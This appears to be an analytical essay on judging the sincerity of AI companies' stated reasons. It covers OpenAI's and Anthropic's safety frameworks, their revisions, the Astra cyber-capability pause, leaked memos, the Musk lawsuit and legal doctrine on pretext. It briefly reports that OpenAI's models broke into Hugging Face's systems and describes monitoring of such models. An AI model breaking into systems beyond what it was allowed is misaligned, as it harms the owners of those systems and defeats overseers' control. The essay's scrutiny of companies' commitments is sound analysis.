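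OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This would be an enormous sacrifice, and the charter's example of a trigger includes a probability and a deadline: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." But outsiders can't observe that probability, and OpenAI named nobody to estimate it. OpenAI could also disqualify any rival by deciding that it was not "value-aligned". The company has not publicly said that any competitor meets the condition, and nobody outside it can show that one does.

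The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new for-profit company to adopt the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions. But the company did not put the promise in its certificate of incorporation, and the group says the promise is not legally binding unless it appears there.

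Six months later Sam Altman published a new list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without the promise to step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise intact, and Altman did not say that the new list replaced it, so Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not explain how the two documents fit together, although he promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He wrote only that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", and did not say what would trigger such a period.

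### When a rival's behavior is the trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they require. The first version, from September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI could help with the defense.

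In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause in a footnote. The new clause would apply if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. That argument has merit, since one company's restraint protects people less when a rival already offers the same dangerous capability, but the new clause was also far more likely to apply than the old one.

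Suppose Anthropic has six serious rivals, and each has a 30% chance of meeting the condition in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. When a company cites a condition this likely to be met, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the evidence is nearly as weak as an excuse found afterwards. The phrase "serious risk" narrows the clause somewhat, but Anthropic decides what is serious, and it can see little of its rivals' safeguards.

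OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and to judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the rival and publish information to support that claim.

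OpenAI's clause is better on most points because outsiders could check whether the company announced an adjustment and whether its safeguards were still stronger. Anthropic's is closer to METR's advice because the company would have to acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own. Neither company would have to say outright that its own scaling was unsafe.

Outsiders can learn something even from a broad clause if the company has a chance to use it and doesn't. When OpenAI explained in September 2026 why it could release a very dangerous model, it relied on the strength of its safeguards rather than its rivals' actions.

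### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI had published the condition relevant to that model, Astra, in April 2025, 16 months before it mattered. A model would be "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

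OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It cited the framework by name, tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the slowdown as required by the framework.

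But OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, although Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites both developments as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

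OpenAI dated the two-week training pause to the period after the Hugging Face break-in, and it restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The Critical rating therefore did not trigger the pause.

The condition better explains the special rules for Astra. From August 7, OpenAI monitored every use of the model with tools, but required this for other strong models only in training and evaluation. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, and said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". A company following only its commercial interest could have kept testing Astra and put off any conclusion, so OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the preliminary result within a day. It would deserve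 more if the break-in had not already given it a strong reason to look careful.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt" means. OpenAI continued developing Astra wherever the work met the new controls. On a generous reading, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI had specified those controls, which it began to do on the day it announced the rating. On a stricter reading, a Critical standard is a written document that others can check, and OpenAI did not mention one in the announcement. The wording allows the generous reading, so the promise required less than it seemed to.

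No independent judge decided whether Astra had reached the threshold. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, who can reject its recommendations. A committee of the nonprofit's board can block a release. The committee's chair can't also sit on the company's board, but *Not For Private Gain* found that the two boards had all but one member in common. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

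CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI also withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Holding back a finished model is expensive, but an outsider would need to know which published threshold "the bar" referred to before counting the decision as honoring a condition announced in advance.

### Rewriting a condition before it applies

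A company can avoid acting on a condition by changing it when it is about to be met. Nobody can then accuse the company of breaking its promise, because the original condition had not yet been met.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to such a model. OpenAI was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra using almost exactly the definition it had published in 2025, so although the update was late, OpenAI had not changed the threshold to accommodate Astra.

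OpenAI's treatment of persuasion looks worse. The first version of its Preparedness Framework had a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, explaining that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. OpenAI had already rated several models "medium" for persuasion, the highest level at which the old rules allowed a release. Removing the category therefore spared OpenAI a restriction that its next models might have triggered, although it announced the change and may well have believed its stated reason.

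On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that its policy required for more dangerous models. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Protecting weights from people who need to work with them is very hard, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. But Anthropic dropped it just before it would have taken effect, when the company had the most to gain from doing so.

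Companies need some freedom to revise their conditions, because a rule written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. An outsider can compare the date of a revision with the first signs that the condition was about to be met, such as rising test scores or a scheduled launch. A revision looks like learning if it was made a year earlier and tightens some rules while loosening others. If it was made days before a launch and only loosens rules, it should count against the company almost as much as breaking the original rule would.

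Companies could also delay when their revisions take effect. The US Constitution prevents a change in congressional pay from taking effect until after the next House election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate raise. An AI company could similarly promise that weaker rules will apply only to models it starts training after the change. That promise would have required Anthropic to hold Claude Opus 4 to the original security standard.

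## What leaked memos, court documents and insiders can show

Companies write their announcements, policies and published conditions for outsiders. Their leaders' private messages and notes can show when they changed their minds, which is the hardest date to find from outside. They can also reveal that the leaders' private reason differed from their public one. If Larch's board minutes recorded the chief executive asking for a good-sounding justification because the payroll money was running out, the minutes would be almost enough on their own to show motivated reasoning.

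Private records rarely distinguish genuine changes of view from motivated reasoning, because people rationalize in private too. If Larch's policy team talked itself into the defense contract, its emails will be full of sincere arguments about democracies. Records of how the team handled evidence, such as a request to double-check only the reports that counted against the contract, would help more.

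### How to weigh a private document

An outsider can ask six questions before deciding how much a document should count.

1. Is it authentic? A company that publishes a document, or apologizes for it, has confirmed it.
2. What was the author's role? A director's notes are evidence of why the board acted, while an engineer's complaint is mostly evidence of what engineers thought.
3. When did the author write it, and how close was that to the decision?
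4. Who did the author expect to read it? A diary has almost no audience, a message to all staff may leak, and executives who expect a lawsuit may write with a judge in mind.
5. Who chose to make it public, and what did they want it to prove?
6. What did they leave out? This includes the sentences around a quotation as well as the documents that nobody quoted.

### OpenAI's founders on money and control

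Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its purpose as a nonprofit. OpenAI had set up a for-profit company in 2019, citing the cost of computing. The lawsuit made public what the founders had written about money in 2017.

OpenAI recalls that in early 2017 its founders began calculating how much computing AGI might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. OpenAI has an interest in this account, but *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which it published, prints notes of a call that September that support it. In the notes, Musk says "gotta figure out how do we transition from non-profit to something" essentially philanthropic that is a "B-corp or C-corp". A B-corp, or benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. OpenAI's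 document says Musk created a B-corp for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

The talks failed over control. In emails that OpenAI later published, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Sam Altman then wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

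OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) reported that it received only about $133 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. In notes from November 2017, Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million for 2018 alone, more than it received in those five years. But he also wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", so the founders were worried about a future shortage rather than a current one.

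These records are good evidence that the need for capital was not a pretext, because the founders discussed it privately long before they gave it as a reason in public. Musk, who later sued them, agreed that OpenAI needed it. The records also show that the founders favored a for-profit by September 2017, 18 months before OpenAI announced one.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman was OpenAI's chief technology officer when he wrote a long private entry on November 6, 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained it through the lawsuit and quoted parts of it in a filing. OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts.

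| What Brockman wrote | Musk's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "we truly want the b-corp" | The founders secretly planned a for-profit | They preferred one, had told Musk so, and would have accepted a well-funded nonprofit |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | They knew their assurances were false | They refused to promise Musk a nonprofit because the promise might have been dishonest |
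| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | They knew a conversion would be wrong | They were considering whether to remove Musk from the board, and decided not to |

OpenAI has the better reading of Brockman's line about a lie, because just before it he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. He was giving a reason not to make a promise. But he also wrote that if they created a for-profit without Musk, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody ever lied to Musk.

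OpenAI created a for-profit only after Musk had left, and Altman sent him a draft of the announcement. According to OpenAI's motion, Musk asked Altman to make explicit that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. The rest of that sentence is blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

Both sides quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers took "essentially philanthropic" from the September call but left out "B-corp or C-corp", which came a moment later. OpenAI ended its extract immediately after the passage about not being honest with Musk.

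During the negotiations with Musk, Brockman asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" He later said he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The question shows that he was thinking about personal wealth while he considered the company's structure, but not that he would have reached a different conclusion without that incentive.

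In the November entry of his journal, Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". The founders therefore had at least three reasons to want a for-profit of their own: capital, control and, in Brockman's case, money for himself. OpenAI mentioned only capital in 2019. Its explanation was probably sincere but incomplete, and we can't tell from the journal how much each reason contributed.

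### What the courts decided

In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up".

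In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she cited Brockman's line about a lie and a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told him that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. The two documents together look worse for Brockman than either does alone. But at that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could side with the person suing, so the ruling was not a finding that Brockman had deceived anyone.

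Musk dropped his fraud claims on April 25, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Those claims would have put the founders' honesty most directly before the jury. He kept his claims that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

Musk testified that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that he and the others had started OpenAI partly so that no single person would control AGI. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Brockman said he and Sutskever had decided against removing Musk from the board because it felt wrong personally. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Zilis did not support Musk's account of the founding promises, and that five witnesses described Altman as dishonest. The testimony about Altman's honesty helps in judging his word, but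 it is weak evidence of why OpenAI wanted a for-profit in 2017, since much of it concerned the board's attempt to fire him in 2023.

On May 18, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. Legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, likewise describe the verdict as being about timing rather than purpose. Musk said he would appeal. No court has decided what motivated OpenAI's founders, so neither side can cite the verdict as proof of their motives.

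### When an opponent chooses the quotation

The jury in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI saw hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Lawyers on each side had chosen their evidence to help them win. A damning remark is much weaker evidence when an opponent has searched thousands of documents for it than when someone finds it by chance.

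Suppose a rival sues Larch, searches 5,000 of its emails, and finds one in which the policy chief wrote of the argument about democracies, "Nobody will buy this." She may have thought the argument was false, or she may have believed it and expected a hostile press. Suppose a line that sounds this bad appears in one email in 1,000 at companies that believe their stated reason, and in one in 100 at companies using a pretext. Finding such a line in an email drawn at random would then give a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of pretext.

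But the rival chose which line to quote. The chance that 5,000 emails from a sincere company contain at least one such line is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. At a company using a pretext, it is practically 100%. The ratio falls to about 1.01, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the quotation.

An explicit confession is different.

| What the rival finds | Frequency at sincere companies | Frequency at companies using a pretext | Ratio if drawn at random | Ratio after searching 5,000 emails |
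|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody will buy this" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1.01 |
| "We made up the argument about democracies" | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 79 |

Sincere companies almost never produce the second sentence. Even a search of 5,000 emails would find an example at only 0.5% of them, compared with 39% of companies using a pretext. Selecting quotations from many emails therefore weakens ambiguous ones as evidence far more than clear ones.

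An outsider can also count the bad lines the search produced. On these figures, a sincere company would have about five lines like "Nobody will buy this" and a company using a pretext would have about 50. If the rival read everything and could show only five, that would be evidence that Larch was sincere. But the frequencies are guesses, and real counts would vary more because one angry week can produce a dozen bad lines.

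Brockman's line about a lie should be discounted heavily because it is ambiguous and an opponent chose it. His remark that Musk's story would be correct is clearer, so it should be discounted less. The extracts OpenAI published in its own defense should also be discounted, because OpenAI chose them.

Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for a note in which OpenAI's founders admitted that they had made up the need for capital, but no such note has become public. That counts in OpenAI's favor, although the founders may have said things they never wrote down.

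### Amodei's message on Gulf investment

In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked Slack message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's employees that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls this an ethical reversal, because Anthropic had opposed taking money from authoritarian regimes.

Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The reason he gave was financial. The Gulf had an enormous amount of capital, and Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. Two months later, the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's next funding round.

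The message fits strategic change. Amodei said that the objection still held and that Anthropic needed the money anyway. He did not claim to have learned that Gulf governments were better than he had thought, or that their money was harmless. A company using a pretext usually hides the incentive, so his openness about it is evidence against a pretext. But he gave this explanation to his staff, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

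His admission also risked less than it seems. Employees would have found out who the investors were, and conceding an objection is a good way to persuade people who share it. A chief executive who writes to all his staff about a controversial subject has to expect a leak, so we can't treat the message as something he would have said only in private.

The message also cannot show whether Anthropic had to stay at the frontier to make AI safer. The argument depends on that belief, which is also very profitable for Anthropic. Amodei would have written much the same message whether he had weighed the question carefully or talked himself into the answer.

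In March 2026 Amodei apologized for another leaked message, a Slack post criticizing the Pentagon and a rival's deal with it, and called the post unpolished, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo* (2026). The post was about the day when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the rival signed its deal, all within a few hours. Amodei apologized after the leak had caused trouble, so he had a reason to disown the post even if he still believed it. But a hasty, angry post is a poor guide to settled opinion. The Gulf message deserves more weight because in it Amodei was explaining a decision that Anthropic then carried out.

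### Three dismissals and a resignation

Insiders can describe discussions that nobody wrote down. But they choose what to tell, and they may have been too far from a decision to know why the company made it.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

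The fired safety team members' individual accounts are more useful than either general claim. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and says talking to it was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

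These accounts don't contradict OpenAI's. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an auditor, and Wang's story does concern access to sensitive information. But a company that wanted to get rid of inconvenient safety staff could also look for violations of this kind. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not disclosed the specific violations. The investigation's written findings would be much better evidence than either side's posts. Until they appear, the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI's commitment to safety is a pretext.

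The dismissals may also mean that outsiders hear less from OpenAI employees in future. In a joint letter, the three wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up. If so, employees' silence will be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, while the company was preparing to go public. Because this went against his financial interest, greed is an unlikely explanation for what he said. However, he gained a very large audience, and he could be sincere but mistaken.

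According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Anthropic has given the same reason for not pausing alone. Coxon had nothing to gain by making his former colleagues look sincere, so his account is good evidence that many of them believe this about competitors. But as a researcher, he was better placed to report his colleagues' views than the board's reasons.

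The company's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's admission is better evidence of the state of that work than Coxon's warning, because he runs it and the admission embarrassed his employer. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

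Coxon and the colleagues who stayed therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether a competitor's likely behavior justifies continuing the work. Those who stayed are paid to continue it, and many of them own shares. Coxon had the same incentive and much of the same evidence but reached the opposite conclusion. His example shows that someone can leave despite the incentive, but it doesn't show whether the others stayed because of the argument about competitors or because of the money.

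## How courts decide whether a stated reason is a pretext

American courts have spent more than fifty years judging organizations' explanations for their decisions, because the legality of a decision often depends on its motive. In most states an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, but not because of race, sex or age, and employers rarely admit to those motives. Judges have therefore worked out who must prove what, and which facts suggest that an explanation is false. Outsiders can use much of this approach to judge AI companies' explanations, though it is better at detecting pretext than motivated reasoning.

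### Making the organization commit to a reason

In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, who then helped block the roads to its plant in protest. When it advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied. The company turned him down, citing the protest. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for deciding such cases.

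1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking. This rules out the most common innocent explanations, so the court presumes discrimination unless the employer explains itself.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason. It has to produce some evidence for the reason, but doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is true.
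3. The applicant must then persuade the court that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

Green won the right to try the third step, and lost at the trial that followed.

A profitable reversal by an AI company is like the first step in that it justifies asking for an explanation but proves little else. The second step makes the company commit to a reason before anyone challenges it. An outsider can do something similar by recording the stated reason and its date before looking for evidence against it.

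In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that if a jury finds the employer's reason false, it may infer discrimination from that and the facts shown at the first step, without further proof. The jury doesn't have to, because the employer may have lied to hide something embarrassing but legal. The company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for keeping poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate, and testified that a manager had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. The Court unanimously restored the jury's verdict for Reeves.

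Suppose a juror starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the stated reason was the real one, a 30% chance that the real reason was age discrimination, and a 20% chance that it was something else the employer hid. If Reeves disproves the stated reason, the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 60% and 40%. A 60% probability of discrimination is enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If the juror had started with 20% for discrimination and 30% for another hidden reason, the probability of discrimination would have risen to only 40%.

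Similarly, proof that Larch's leaders never believed their argument about democracies would show that the argument was a pretext, but not that they wanted the money. They might have been doing a favor for a friend in the ministry.

### Four signs of a false reason

Courts distrust an organization that gives conflicting reasons for one decision. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), Georgia prosecutors had struck every Black person left in the jury pool for a murder trial. Their explanations changed over the years and conflicted with their own notes, and the Supreme Court counted both facts against them. An explanation that only becomes more detailed doesn't raise the same suspicion, since most people say more when questioned.

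Close timing can also suggest a motive, but the Court limited its use in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001). Shirley Breeden said her employer had transferred her for complaining about harassment. The Court wrote that the timing has to be "very close" to show causation by itself, and that a gap of 20 months was no evidence of it. Breeden had also sued shortly before the transfer, but her supervisor had been considering the transfer before learning of the lawsuit. Going ahead with something an employer was already considering is not evidence of retaliation, even when the timing is close.

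Comparators are people in a similar position whom the organization treated differently. In Green's case, the Court said it would be especially relevant if McDonnell Douglas had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious. The prosecutors in *Foster* had accepted white jurors to whom their stated objections applied equally. Courts disagree about how similar a comparator must be, and a strict enough standard would leave no one to compare.

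The remaining sign is a departure from normal procedure. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated, low-income housing. The Court listed evidence that could reveal a discriminatory purpose, including the events leading up to a decision, unusual steps in making it, and what officials said at the time. The Court noted that the refusal would have looked very different if the village had suddenly tightened the zoning when it learned of the plan. But the land had been zoned for single-family homes since 1959 and the village had followed its usual process, so the village won.

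An outsider could apply this test to an AI company that normally sends policy changes through a safety committee but skips the committee for one profitable change. Finding out what the normal procedure was would be difficult.

### When an agency changes its mind

The rules for government agencies that reverse themselves fit this question more closely than employment law does. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed the broadcasting regulator's decision to start punishing isolated swear words that it had previously let pass. The Court held that an agency must show it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the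 old policy.

This rule does not bind AI companies, but it is a good minimum standard for them. Google would have failed it in February 2025, because its executives explained their views on national security without mentioning the pledges Google deleted that day. Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment would pass the first part of the rule, at least toward its own staff, because Dario Amodei told them plainly which principle the company was giving up.

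*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerns reasons given after a decision. In 2017 the department ended a program protecting people brought to the United States illegally as children. Nine months later, after a court had found its explanation inadequate, a new secretary offered more reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider those that had played no part in the original decision. The Court said the department could either elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision with new reasons.

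The rule is useful to outsiders too. OpenAI's changelog gave clarity as the reason for deleting its ban on military use. After *The Intercept* found the deletion, OpenAI told reporters that it was partly meant to allow national security projects. A court reviewing an agency would have considered only the reason in the changelog. Outsiders don't have to be that strict, because a late reason can still be the true one, as it probably was in this case.

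In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court went further and found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had given a contrived reason for his decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question from the start of his tenure, and that his staff looked for an agency to request it and approached others before the Justice Department agreed. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss a better way to get the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

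The Court also held that adding the question was a reasonable choice on the evidence, and that unstated motives alongside a genuine reason would not have been enough to strike down the decision. Ross lost because the reason he gave did not explain his decision. A company can likewise make a defensible decision and still lie about its reasons.

### OpenAI's reasons for restructuring

OpenAI announced a restructuring plan in December 2024 and a different one in May 2025, which makes it a natural case for the test of shifting explanations. Both plans would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025.

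| What would change | OpenAI's explanation in December 2024 | OpenAI's explanation in May 2025 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors would get ordinary shares | At this scale, investors need "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" | Serving everyone will take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions | No |
| The nonprofit's control of the business | It would end, leaving the nonprofit with shares and charitable work | It would continue, after talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general | The plan changed, and OpenAI gave a reason for the change |
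| Caps on investors' returns would go | They belonged to a structure too unusual for investors | They made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not with many competitors | No, but the second reason is new |

OpenAI was consistent about needing capital. It had given the same reason in 2019, and private records from 2017 that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit agree with it. Investors' contracts also support it. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and the funding round that SoftBank led in 2025 could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if the change was not complete by the end of the year. The pressure OpenAI cited was real, though OpenAI had helped create it by agreeing to those terms.

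In December, OpenAI explained why the nonprofit would give up control, and in May it explained why the nonprofit would keep it. These were different decisions, so the explanations don't look inconsistent. By the standard in *Fox*, OpenAI did fairly well, because it acknowledged the change and named the officials it had consulted. It was less open about how much choice it had, given that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the first plan.

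The May plan counts against one part of the December explanation. OpenAI had presented ending the nonprofit's control as part of a package that would help it raise money, but then raised the money with the nonprofit still formally in charge. Giving up control was therefore unnecessary, though OpenAI may have sincerely thought it was necessary.

The explanation for removing the caps is weaker. When OpenAI introduced them in 2019, it described them as a way to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, and did not make them depend on how many rivals it had. An outsider applying *Regents* would ask why that condition first appeared when OpenAI wanted to drop the caps. A crowded market makes it less likely that one company will earn the extraordinary profits the caps were meant to limit, but then the caps would seldom have taken effect, and keeping them would have cost investors little.

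The *Financial Times* reported in October 2024 that the new structure would also help OpenAI resist a hostile takeover. OpenAI did not publicly give this as a main reason. Under *Department of Commerce*, an additional private motive does not turn a genuine reason into a pretext, so the takeover motive does little to show that OpenAI's stated reasons were pretextual.

On the whole, OpenAI passes the test. Its main reason did not shift, which is evidence against pretext but not against motivated reasoning.

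### Two courts and one Pentagon memo

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026, two courts had to judge the Pentagon's explanation for declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had made the declaration in two letters, each citing a different statute. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

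On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She used every sign of pretext described above in her reasoning.

- **Timing.** President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei publicly refused the terms. The four-page memo meant to justify the designation came one business day later.
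- **Shifting reasons.** The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, declared on March 17 that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from future updates.
- **Comparators.** The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
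- **Procedure.** Regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Nothing in the record discussed less drastic measures, which the statute required the Pentagon to consider.

Michael's conduct also contradicted his memo. On March 2 he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, and on March 4 he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

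Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government had to prove that it would have imposed the punishment anyway, not just that it could have. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years while granting Anthropic high security clearances and praising its work.

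On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinions.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from a 2010 defense bill | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
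| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to function |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
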